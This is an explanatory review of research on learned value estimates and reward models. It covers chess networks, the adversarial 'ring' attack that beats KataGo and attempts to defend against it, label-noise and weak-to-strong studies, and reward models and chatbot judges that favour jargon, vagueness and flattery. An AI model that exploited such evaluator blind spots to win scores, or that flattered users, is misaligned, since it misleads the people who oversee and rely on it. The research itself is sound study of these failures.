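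Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the problem by using Stockfish during play. When the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluations confirmed this, they used Stockfish's choice among the five. They also needed a fix for repetition. A chess game is drawn when the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect repetitions. They therefore checked for them outside the network and gave a score of 50% to any move that would repeat a position for the third time.

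The network's difficulty in finishing games may also help explain why its rating was much higher against people than against programs. People tend to resign when they are hopelessly behind, but programs play on, so the network has to play the part of the game it plays worst. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings aren't comparable. They didn't determine how much each factor contributes.

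### Learning from the results of human games

A designer can train a network to predict who won a game instead of using an engine to evaluate the position. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* with Allie, a program trained on 91 million Lichess games to play like humans. Allie's network takes the moves so far and both players' ratings as input, and has separate outputs for the next move, how long the player will think, and the result of the game.

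The output for the result is a number v between −1, a win for black, and 1, a win for white. Training reduces the squared difference between v and what happened. If white wins a share p of the games that look like this one and black wins the rest, the average loss is

p(v − 1)² + (1 − p)(v + 1)²,

which is smallest when v = 2p − 1. If white wins 70% of the time, the best prediction is 0.4. So "value" in Allie means the average result when people with these ratings play on from here. It doesn't mean the result with perfect play.

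This kind of value can be more useful for predicting the results of games. Allie's predictions correlated with the results about as well as Stockfish's, even though Stockfish examined a million positions for each estimate, and at some stages of the game Allie did slightly better. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues point out that Allie, unlike Stockfish, is given the players' ratings.

Because Allie's network predicts moves and results separately, its developers could compare play based only on the predicted moves with play that also uses the predicted results. They tested several versions in 7,483 games against people on Lichess. One version chose its moves at random, weighted by the probabilities predicted for a player with the opponent's rating. Another always played the most probable move for a player rated 2500. Two more started with the predicted moves, looked ahead through possible continuations,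 and used the predicted results to choose between them. The table shows the playing strength implied by each version's results.

| How Allie chose its moves | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted moves, at the opponent's level | 1134 | 2136 |
| Most probable move for a player rated 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Looking ahead, same amount on every move | 1180 | 2318 |
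| Looking ahead more where people would think longer | 1196 | 2528 |

The version of Allie that relied only on predicted moves imitated weak players well but grandmasters poorly. Strong players work out variations before they move, and a network may not be able to predict the result in a single step. When Allie looked ahead using its learned predictions of game results, it gained almost 400 points against the strongest players. All of its training data came from people, so it must have learned something useful about value from the results of their games that its move predictions alone didn't reflect.

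Allie also learned to resign, which can never improve a player's result, since the opponent might still blunder if the game continues. People resign anyway, as a courtesy and to save time, so a good imitation must do so too. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person had resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the person had played on. This was a success for its designers, who wanted a humanlike opponent, but it would have been a flaw copied from people if they had wanted a program that scored as many points as possible.

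### Learning from results against itself

KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, learns by playing against itself and doesn't need human games. One part of its network, called the value head, learns from the results to predict which side will win. A program decides these results by applying the rules, so they contain no human misjudgements. To choose a move, KataGo looks ahead through possible continuations and uses the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches.

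In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Large groups are usually safe, but a large group can still be captured if it lacks enough space of its own and can't capture enemy stones in time.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The program could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies but couldn't see the weights. The first version won by getting KataGo to end the game early when KataGo wasn't looking ahead, and a simple rule about passing stopped that. The next version exposed a much deeper problem. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounded and captured it.

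This attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players. The attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million. By the Elo formula, a score of 97.3% implies a lead of more than 600 points over a superhuman program. But the attacking program plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Elo gives each player a single rating, so it can't represent a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

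The value head is clearly at fault in these games. For most of the game KataGo predicted that it would win with more than 99% confidence, and it often didn't predict a loss until one move before its opponent captured the ring. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on a position with a closed ring and on one where a single changed stone broke the ring. The activations were fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Later training against the attack altered the network in the same places. This suggests where the misjudgement happens, but they didn't work out what the network computes there.

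People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the attacking program's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his own games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many players had studied with it, but ordinary use had not revealed the weakness.

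### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games in positions where the ring attack was already under way. Within months, the original attacking program won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo. This suggests KataGo had misjudged the rings partly because they hardly ever arose in its games against itself. Once the games included them, the results were enough to correct KataGo's estimates for such positions.

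But the repair didn't protect KataGo against slightly different rings. After further training, the attacking program won 47% of its games against the repaired KataGo, which examined about 4,000 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was the developers' own, which by then used more starting positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns training against each other. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's usual kind of network might judge groups by their local appearance and so overlook large rings.

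| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Offers that KataGo should refuse | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
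| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds made attacks harder, and one new attack won 81% of games against a fast version of KataGo but only 4% when KataGo searched further. But every defended program still lost many games to some attacker, usually one using another version of the ring. People find the differences between the rings trivial and can learn to defend against all of them at once.

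The only attack in the table that doesn't use a ring exploits a rule against repeating an earlier position. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule forbids the recapture, and the opponent rescues a group that had seemed dead. KataGo's input marks the moves this rule forbids, so the mistake isn't due to missing information about the current position.

The vision transformer result shows that KataGo's usual type of network isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is the likely cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works against those copies, and they may rarely exploit its mistakes. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but hadn't tested this.

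Unlike a network trained on mistaken ratings, KataGo learned from the true results of real games. What it learned still depended on its source, because those games contained the positions KataGo tends to reach and the replies it tends to make. An estimate can fit such games extremely well and be badly wrong about a game against a different opponent.

### One losing sacrifice, four training signals

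The chess raters from the worked example, who overrate showy sacrifices, help to show when the good move differs from the one the source would choose. Suppose a beginner can choose between a sacrifice and a quiet move that leads to an even game. The sacrifice loses if the opponent finds the one good reply and wins otherwise. Among beginners, 60% play the sacrifice and 30% of opponents find the reply, while 95% of grandmaster opponents would find it.

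| Training signal | What the best-fitting network learns about the sacrifice | Move it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners' moves | Beginners play it 60% of the time | The sacrifice |
| A strong engine's scores | It loses | The quiet move |
| Results of beginners' games | It wins 70% of the time | The sacrifice |
| Results of a program's games against itself | It depends on whether the program finds the reply | Either |

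The beginners' moves favour the sacrifice because it is popular, and their results favour it because it works. If every opponent learned how to answer it, the sacrifice would remain just as popular, but new results would soon count against it. For grandmasters the same calculation gives it a 5% chance of winning, so a network like Allie, which is given the players' ratings, could correctly rate it highly in the beginners' game and poorly in the grandmasters' game.

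The engine's score is the best guide to perfect play, but its top move isn't the best choice for every player. A beginner who wants to win this game should play the sacrifice. In a more complicated position, the engine might recommend a line that works only if the player finds ten difficult moves in a row. Ruoss and colleagues' network had a milder form of this problem when it failed to carry out a forced mate.

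Self-play is the hardest case to predict, because the result depends on whether the program finds the reply when it plays the other side. If it usually does, it learns that the sacrifice loses. If it overlooks the reply, it wrongly learns to treat the sacrifice as sound, and more such games would only make it more confident until it met an opponent who knew the reply.

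## When the labels are wrong, does a stronger model learn the truth or the errors?

In the comments on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Turner and Wentworth disagreed about two studies of networks trained on wrong labels and tested against correct ones. One study added random labels to pictures. The other took its labels from a weaker model, whose mistakes, like people's, depend on the case.

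### Random labels and biased labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added images with random labels. With 100 random labels for every correct one, one network still recognised 91% of new digits. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were right, including the random labels that were correct by chance. Guessing every label would have made about 10 right. The simplest network recognised only about 40% of new digits, and larger networks generally tolerated the noise better.

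A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose there are m possible labels and α random labels for every correct one. An image then has its right label with probability

(1 + α/m) / (1 + α),

and any particular wrong label with probability (α/m) / (1 + α). For ten digits and 20 random labels per correct one, these come to 14.3% and 9.5%. A network that fits the labels perfectly gives the right digit a probability of only 14.3%, but no other digit gets more, and the test counts only the network's top choice. A chess network at low temperature benefits in the same way when weak players scatter their blunders over many moves.

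Rolnick and colleagues then biased the noise towards particular digits, so that images of a 4, for example, might often be labelled 9. They used 20 noisy labels per correct one and varied how often the most common wrong label appeared. Accuracy stayed close to its level with evenly spread noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. When the two were equally common, accuracy fell from almost 90% to about 50%, by Wentworth's reading of the graph.

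In Davis's dialogue, Simplicia cites this experiment as a reason to expect biased human ratings to do only a little damage. Turner made a similar argument. He thought Yudkowsky's item 20 predicted that errors would keep increasing with the share of 1s labelled as 7s, because that mistake has a very short description. In the experiment, errors barely increased over most of the range.

Wentworth replied that this is what we should expect from item 20. If 20% of the 1s are labeled 7, the network learns to give "7" a probability of about 20% when shown a 1. Its top choice is still "1", so its accuracy hardly changes. Accuracy should drop to about 50% when the two labels are equally common, and to almost zero once "7" is more common. On his account, raters' mistakes matter only when most raters make the same mistake in a given case.

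Another commenter objected that accuracy falls sooner than Wentworth's account predicts. In a test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy declined steadily as random labels were added, even though the right label was always the most common. The commenter suggested the networks might have had too little data to learn to ignore the noise.

Other results from Rolnick and colleagues support that explanation. A network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy when each came with 10 random labels, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. They also simulated training in which every step averages over all possible images and labels, so that the effects of the random labels cancel exactly. Accuracy then didn't fall as the noise increased. They tried this only with evenly spread noise and a small network, but the result suggests that the early decline comes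 from limited training and not from the labels' average effect.

So Wentworth's account fits the experiment well, though he thought the experiment was little evidence about item 20 either way. One reason to agree is that the wrong labels depended only on which digit an image showed. Suppose that 40% of the 1s are labeled 7. If those 1s were chosen at random, the network's best guess for every 1 is still "1". If they are exactly the 1s with a slanted stroke, the share of wrong labels is the same, but the network can learn to call slanted 1s "7" and will then get 40% of the 1s wrong.

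The right label therefore has to be the most common one within every group of cases that the network can tell apart. Among chess positions with a tempting sacrifice, the raters' most common label is wrong. Rolnick and colleagues' data contained no group like this.

### A weak model in place of the human rater

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied mistakes that do depend on the case. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know what would happen when people had to train models that knew more than they did. They couldn't test this directly, so they used a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The experiment had three steps:

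1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for half of a dataset, then have it label the other half. This model is the teacher.
2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the teacher's labels, mistakes included. This model is the student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of how well the student could have done.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

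PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

A student that does no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0%, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 100%. In a test with photographs, the teacher labelled 56.6% of new images correctly. The student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%, so the PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or 41.5%. A smaller student with the same teacher was less accurate, at 60.7%, but had a higher PGR, about 58%, because its ceiling was only 63.7%.

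The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The models did three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets turned into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. In the chess task, the model read the moves leading up to a puzzle and had to give the best next move. In the reward-modelling task, which used OpenAI's own data for training ChatGPT, the model had to predict which of two answers a person had preferred.

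| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning | With a larger student and the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Over 20% even for very large gaps, and often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest teachers, and up to about 40% or more when the gap is small | PGR falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | PGR stays roughly level |

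Nearly every student did better than its teacher, although training rewarded it only for matching the teacher's labels. The language results seem to support Turner, since larger students made better use of the same flawed labels. The chess results seem less favourable. Larger students did better when trained on correct labels, but their accuracy levelled off when they were trained on the teacher's labels. Some students with very weak teachers solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning.

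Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by adding models of intermediate size. The small teacher trained a slightly larger model, which then labelled new puzzles for the next one, and so on up to the largest. This helped most when the gap between the first and last models was large. It helped only slightly on language tasks in early tests and not at all in reward modelling.

For reward modelling, the "correct" label was the answer a person had chosen. The low PGR therefore means that students learned little of what a weaker model had missed about human preferences. It doesn't measure whether they learned which answer was really better, because a student with a PGR of 100% would only match the ceiling model at predicting people's choices. The chess task is closer to the question of whether a model learns the truth or the ratings, since a puzzle has a best move whatever the teacher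 chooses.

### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues also tried a training method that gives weight to the student's own answers. For each yes-or-no question, the student's target is

(1 − a) × teacher's label + a × student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

For the largest students, a rises to 0.75 early in training. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 90% chance of being correct and the student's prediction rounds to "incorrect". The target is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0, or 22.5%, so training moves the student towards its own prediction.

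With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. The method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the student was small.

The method depends on the student's first answers being better than the teacher's. If the student had learned the same error as its teacher in pretraining, the extra term would reinforce it. This matters when the teachers are human raters, because language models are pretrained on a great deal of text by people who share the raters' misconceptions.

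### How many of the student's mistakes are copies?

A student that was always right would agree with its teacher only when the teacher was right. If the teacher was right 60% of the time, they would agree on 60% of questions. Burns and colleagues found that, on all three kinds of task, students usually agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, and concluded that the students were copying some of the teachers' errors.

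Wentworth used rough figures read from the graphs to estimate how often the student copied the teacher's errors on one language task. The teacher was right on about 60% of questions. The student agreed with about 90% of those right answers, so it made its own mistakes on 10% of 60%, or 6% of all questions. It also agreed with about 70% of the teacher's wrong answers, which adds 70% of 40%, or 28%. The student was therefore wrong on about 34% of questions. Wentworth attributed the 28 percentage points of shared errors to copying and concluded that copied errors were already the main obstacle to better performance.

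Another commenter replied that the student would have made some of the same mistakes even if it had trained on correct labels. Some questions are hard for both models, and similar models tend to make similar mistakes. When the teacher and student are about the same size, they give nearly the same answers anyway, so very few of their shared errors can be due to copying.

Separating the two requires knowing how often the student fails after training on correct labels. After such training on a sample of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues' largest models still got 18% of answers wrong on average. If that figure applied to Wentworth's example, the teacher's labels would have added 16 percentage points to the student's errors, not 28, which would still be nearly half of its mistakes. The figures come from different sets of tasks, so this only illustrates how much the estimate depends on the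 comparison.

Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. Turner cited this as evidence that models don't fit a weak teacher's predictable errors more closely as they get larger. The trend was clearest on the questions the teacher got wrong, and it also appeared in chess and reward modelling. But the commenter's objection to Wentworth also applies here. A larger student finds fewer questions hard, so it would share fewer mistakes with a small teacher even if it were just as prone to copying as a smaller one.

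Changes during training give clearer evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy against the correct answers often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. The test questions didn't become harder, so the decline must come from fitting the teacher's labels. Tyre's account of early training implies this pattern.

Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR on the language tasks by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. But finding that moment took correct labels, which nobody has for tasks people can't judge. Stopping when the student best matched the teacher's labels on new questions missed about 10 of the 15 points. One commenter on Davis's dialogue thought careful stopping could usually keep larger students from getting worse, but that their performance would probably level off because their training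 would have to stop so early. This would depend on whether increasing model size speeds up learning the task more than learning the errors.

Even the copying students may have represented the correct answers fairly well. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on correct labels for a sample of language tasks. The probes were right 72% of the time on the original pretrained model and 78% after it had been fine-tuned on a weak teacher's labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the model's activations. The probes were also noticeably more accurate than the students' own answers, which therefore didn't make full use of this information.

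### Mistakes that are easy to predict

A small language model makes an odd mixture of mistakes, which may be hard for a larger model to predict. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher's mistakes are easier or harder to copy.

One experiment used simple linear classifiers trained on a pretrained model's activations for a set of science questions. Each teacher classifier could use only some of the numbers in the activations. Its student could use those and more, so it could reproduce the teacher's answers exactly. The student ended up barely more accurate than its teacher.

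They then made a second set of labels by randomly flipping some of the correct ones until the set was exactly as accurate as the teacher's. A student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves. In a third test, they added random mistakes to the teacher's answers. The student avoided most of the added mistakes and returned to roughly the teacher's accuracy. It had learned to give the answers the teacher would give, including the wrong ones.

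The same difference appeared when they fine-tuned whole language models. They flipped the labels of the longest questions in a dataset, again matching the error rate of a real weak teacher. "Long questions have the opposite answer" is an easy rule to learn, and the students learned it much faster than they learned a real teacher's mistakes. When the flips were random, students often kept improving throughout training.

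In the most extreme test, each question ended with a remark that the answer was correct or incorrect, matching the teacher's label, followed by "What do you think?" The student could therefore match every label by repeating the remark. Average PGR fell from about 20% on the original questions to 0.2%. With the method that gives weight to the student's own answers, it fell from about 80% to 4.6%.

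These tests support the central claim of item 20 more directly than the experiments with digits do. When the labels are equally accurate, networks copy mistakes that follow an easy rule and largely ignore random ones. The tests don't show how much networks would copy the mistakes of human raters, which are neither random nor as simple as a rule about the length of a question. A preference for confident answers might be nearly that simple, but a shared misunderstanding of a point of law might be much harder to predict from the wording of an answer.

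### Why the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why students might do worse with human teachers. The first is that future models will probably represent human judgement much more clearly than GPT-4 represented the judgement of a small model. Text written by people shows a model what people tend to believe, but GPT-4's pretraining was not meant to teach it which mistakes a particular small model would make. A person's mistakes may therefore be easier for a student to predict, and so to copy, and the finding that larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less might not hold with human teachers.

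The second reason is that the pretraining data already contained human-level answers. Simple science questions, for instance, are common on the web, and the student has probably seen similar ones with their answers. A weak teacher then only has to bring out what the student has already learned. On many language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning, which supports this interpretation. If a future model worked out something that no person had written down, a human teacher might find it harder to bring out.

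The test with photographs was partly a response to this second worry. The student was a linear classifier on top of a network trained on images without category labels. It still recovered 41.5% of the gap, or about 58% with the smaller network, so the method can work when a student hasn't seen the answers. But the categories were ordinary objects, and the teacher's mistakes weren't chosen to be easy to predict. Burns and colleagues also suggested having eight- or nine-year-old children label data for the strongest models, which would test both worries more directly.

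### What later work found about inherited errors

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) summarises several theoretical results on when students inherit their teachers' errors. Lang and colleagues (2024) and Wu and Sahai (2024) found that a student repeats its teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets it correct them, for example when a mislabelled case closely resembles others that the teacher labelled correctly. Xue and colleagues (2025) studied a different limit, that a teacher's labels can't convey distinctions the teacher doesn't represent. Charikar and colleagues (2024) related the student's advantage over its teacher to how badly it fits the teacher's labels. This agrees with the appendix by Burns and colleagues, where a student that could fit its teacher perfectly gained almost nothing.

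If wrong labels cause the problem, one remedy is to remove them before training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network, which they call a trust function, that takes the teacher's activations after it has given an answer and estimates whether that answer is correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that the trust function rated most reliable. For comparison, they trained other students on the same number of labels, either picked at random from the teacher's or all correct.

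They measured the result by "recovery", which differs from PGR in its starting point:

recovery = (student after training − student before training) / (ceiling − student before training).

Measured recovery can depend heavily on the starting point. In the tests of general knowledge, one teacher scored 43.1%, and its largest student scored 73.8% before training and 81.2% after training on correct labels. Training on randomly chosen labels from the teacher raised the student to 74.7%, a recovery of 12% measured from the student's initial score. PGR, which is measured from the teacher's score, would be 83%, and it would be 81% even if the student had learned nothing from the teacher. A high PGR can therefore partly reflect what the student could already do. With the labels that the trust function selected, the student reached 80.9%, almost the same as with correct labels.

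The chess tests used puzzles from Lichess. The table shows the share of test puzzles that each of four students solved. OLMo2 and Qwen3 are families of openly available language models, and the number after the family name gives the model's size in billions of weights.

| Teacher (its own score) | Student | Random choice of teacher's labels | Labels chosen by the trust function | Correct labels |
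|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-7B | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% |
| OLMo2-1B (28.5%) | OLMo2-13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (6.9%) | Qwen3-14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

The trust function helped in all four cases. The OLMo2 students still fell well short of what correct labels achieved, while the largest Qwen3 student did better with the selected labels than with correct ones. Every student had scored 0% before training, so recovery here also includes any gain from learning to answer puzzles in the required format. For the OLMo2 student with 13 billion weights, the selected labels gave a recovery of 76% but a PGR of only 50%.

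The largest Qwen3 student scored 44.1% when trained on the teacher's labels that the trust function kept, but only 39.9% when trained on correct labels for ordinary puzzles. Most of this advantage came from which puzzles the trust function kept. It favoured easier puzzles, and about 95% of the labels it kept matched the official solution. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the other 5% with the official solutions, the student still scored 43.6%. The score may not have risen because some of the replaced labels were good moves, as Stockfish often rated the teacher's move above the official one in those puzzles.

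Choosing easy puzzles wasn't enough by itself. Uzunoğlu and colleagues picked random puzzles with the same spread of difficulty and used the teacher's labels without checking them. The largest student then solved 35.9% of test puzzles, fewer than when the puzzles were chosen fully at random.

They also repeated the process in a chain of models, as Burns and colleagues had done with chess. Each student became the teacher of a larger one, starting from the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights. The final student, with 14 billion, solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. A chain without the trust function reached 39.1%. The chain seems to work much better when something removes each teacher's mistakes before the next model can learn them.

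### Could a filter catch raters' mistakes?

A trust function must itself be trained on correct labels. For chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on other puzzles from the same collection, with their solutions. For general knowledge and mathematics, they trained it on labelled questions from a different dataset, and it still worked well. It worked less well when the kind of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

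The method is harder to use with human raters. It uses the teacher's activations, so a developer would need a model that imitates the raters, or some other information about how each rater reached a judgement. Someone would also have to mark a sample of the ratings as right or wrong. If the people marking the chess ratings also overrated showy sacrifices, they would mark the inflated ratings as right, and the filter would learn to keep them.

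Discarding every human rating that might be wrong could also leave a model with clean labels for easy cases but very little guidance on hard ones. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, using several maximum difficulty ratings between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in their training data. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did no better than models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

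## What do reward models trained on human preferences respond to?

A program can compute the state of an Othello board, but not the quality of an answer about exercise or modern art. Researchers who test whether a reward model's score depends on quality or on something that merely accompanies it therefore need a substitute for true quality, and their findings depend on which substitute they use.

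### The rater gap and the prediction gap

A reward model can go wrong in two ways. Raters may prefer the worse answer, and a model that predicts their preferences well will then score that answer higher. The model may also mispredict which answer raters would prefer, and training reduces only this second kind of error.

A reward model's disagreements with its raters can correct the raters' mistakes or add to them. Suppose raters pick the better answer in 85 of 100 pairs, and a reward model agrees with them in 80. If the 20 disagreements include all 15 of the raters' mistakes, the model is right in 95 pairs. If all 20 are in pairs where the raters were right, the model is right in only 65. So we can't work out how often a reward model is right from how often it agrees with its raters, even if we know how often the raters are right.

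On tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics, researchers can measure both the rater gap and the prediction gap by comparing the ratings and the reward model's scores with the truth. On other tasks, they can write two versions of an answer that differ in one feature, such as length, then see which version the reward model scores higher and which one people prefer. This measures the prediction gap, but it is evidence about the rater gap only if there is a separate reason to think the feature doesn't improve the answer. Researchers can also look for the rating, or for quality itself, in a network's activations, but they still need an outside standard to tell which of the two they have found.

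### Changing one feature at a time

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of that feature, then rewrote the new version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, instead of with the original, keeps the side effects of rewriting out of the result. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

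All four reward models were trained on the same public preference dataset. Averaged over the five features, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was highest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, where the models favoured the altered answers much more often than people did. It was lowest for lists, at roughly 15%.

The models had learned that people like lists, but the low disagreement rate for lists is weak evidence that they had learned when a list suits the question. The models scored the list version higher about nine times in ten, and people chose it about as often. Two judges who each pick lists 90% of the time, regardless of the question, would disagree in only 18% of pairs. With flattery, people chose the flattering version about half the time, and the models scored it higher slightly less often. The models and people disagreed in about 41%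 of these pairs, not far below the 50% expected if their choices were unrelated.

Part of the measured conflict may come from people who had no preference. They could answer "tie", which counts as not preferring the altered version, while a reward model almost always scores one version higher.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. Raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it, and the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one had a list. Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices on the altered pairs and at −0.12 with people's choices. They conclude that reward models turn slight patterns in the data into strong preferences.

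The formula for training reward models explains how this could happen even if the model fits its data well. A 54.4% chance of being chosen corresponds to a lead of only 0.18 points. Other differences between the answers easily outweigh that lead in an ordinary pair, but when two answers differ only in jargon, the one with jargon scores higher every time. The test counts only which answer scored higher, so a small lead looks like a strong preference. Similarly, a language model at low temperature can turn a slight majority among chess players into a move it always plays.

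But the models were also wrong about how much people like jargon. When answers differed only in jargon, people liked it less than the training data would suggest. Technical words may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, and the ratings don't show whether raters were rewarding the words or the expertise. Armstrong's smiling faces with "happy" written on them are ambiguous in the same way, and in both cases every label could be correct.

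The researchers tried to correct the models by fine-tuning them on new pairs, with one of the features added to the answer people had rejected. The models' average rate of conflict with the human majority fell to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about four or five points for lists and flattery, which the models had not favoured more than people did. This gives some support to Tyre's hope for extra examples, though someone had to suspect each feature first. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed, so models can score equally well on it while responding quite differently to jargon and vagueness.

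The study also included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, three chatbots that developers use as judges by asking them which answer is better. They chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time. People were evenly split, so the chatbots can't have been accurately reproducing these people's preferences.

### When the rating may be the mistake

A reward model that contradicts a rating may be correcting it. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in a reward model with 435 million weights by comparing it before and after training on Anthropic's public dataset of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo marked 19 features in each dialogue, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score. Before training, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text, other things being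 equal. Afterwards it scored 2.09 points higher. The points added for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. At least by GPT-4 Turbo's markings, training on ratings made the model favour harmlessness, which its developers wanted, and give less weight to eloquence, a matter of style.

Even after training, the reward model gave a higher score to the answer people had rejected in 26% of the pairs. In 18% of the pairs, it did so both before and after training. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice in only 34% of those pairs, compared with 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched people both times.

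Many of the disputed ratings may be wrong or arbitrary. The reward model matched 74% of the ratings, about as often as Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other, so it may be close to the best anyone could do on such a task. But two language models can also agree because they share a misreading of what "helpful" means. The 26% of ratings the reward model didn't match measures the prediction gap on pairs it had trained on, and an unknown part of that is actually the rater gap.

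The same difficulty arises in benchmarks that treat human judgements as the correct answers. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) asked large language models to judge whether a summary says only what its article supports, which a careful reader can check. Given the same instructions as the human annotators, the models matched the annotators' verdicts on 70% to 74% of 7,793 summaries. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with only 73% for the annotators.

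An older model trained on annotators' verdicts agreed with them more closely than the large models did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with at most 0.50. It may be better at spotting unsupported claims, or it may have learned the annotators' habits, including their mistakes. Gehrmann mentions flaws in the annotations as one possible explanation. Either would raise the correlation, so someone would have to recheck the summaries on which the trained model and the large models disagree to tell these explanations apart.

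### Scoring every one-word answer

Tests of chosen features can find only what researchers think to look for. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoided this limit by scoring every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" It tested ten leading open reward models, whose vocabularies contain about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

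Two of the models came from the same developer. The one built on Google's Gemma 2 gave its highest score to "LOVE", and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.2 gave its highest score to "freedom". The entries they scored lowest differed even more. Words for violence and cruelty filled the bottom of the Gemma model's list, while the bottom of the Llama model's list was mostly fragments of computer code. Terms for minority groups also appeared near the bottom of both lists.

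The researchers took a human ranking from a website where more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things with Wikipedia pages. They compared this ranking with each reward model's scores using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau between the human ranking and a reward model was 0.29, which means they agreed on about 65% of pairs. The average between two reward models was 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

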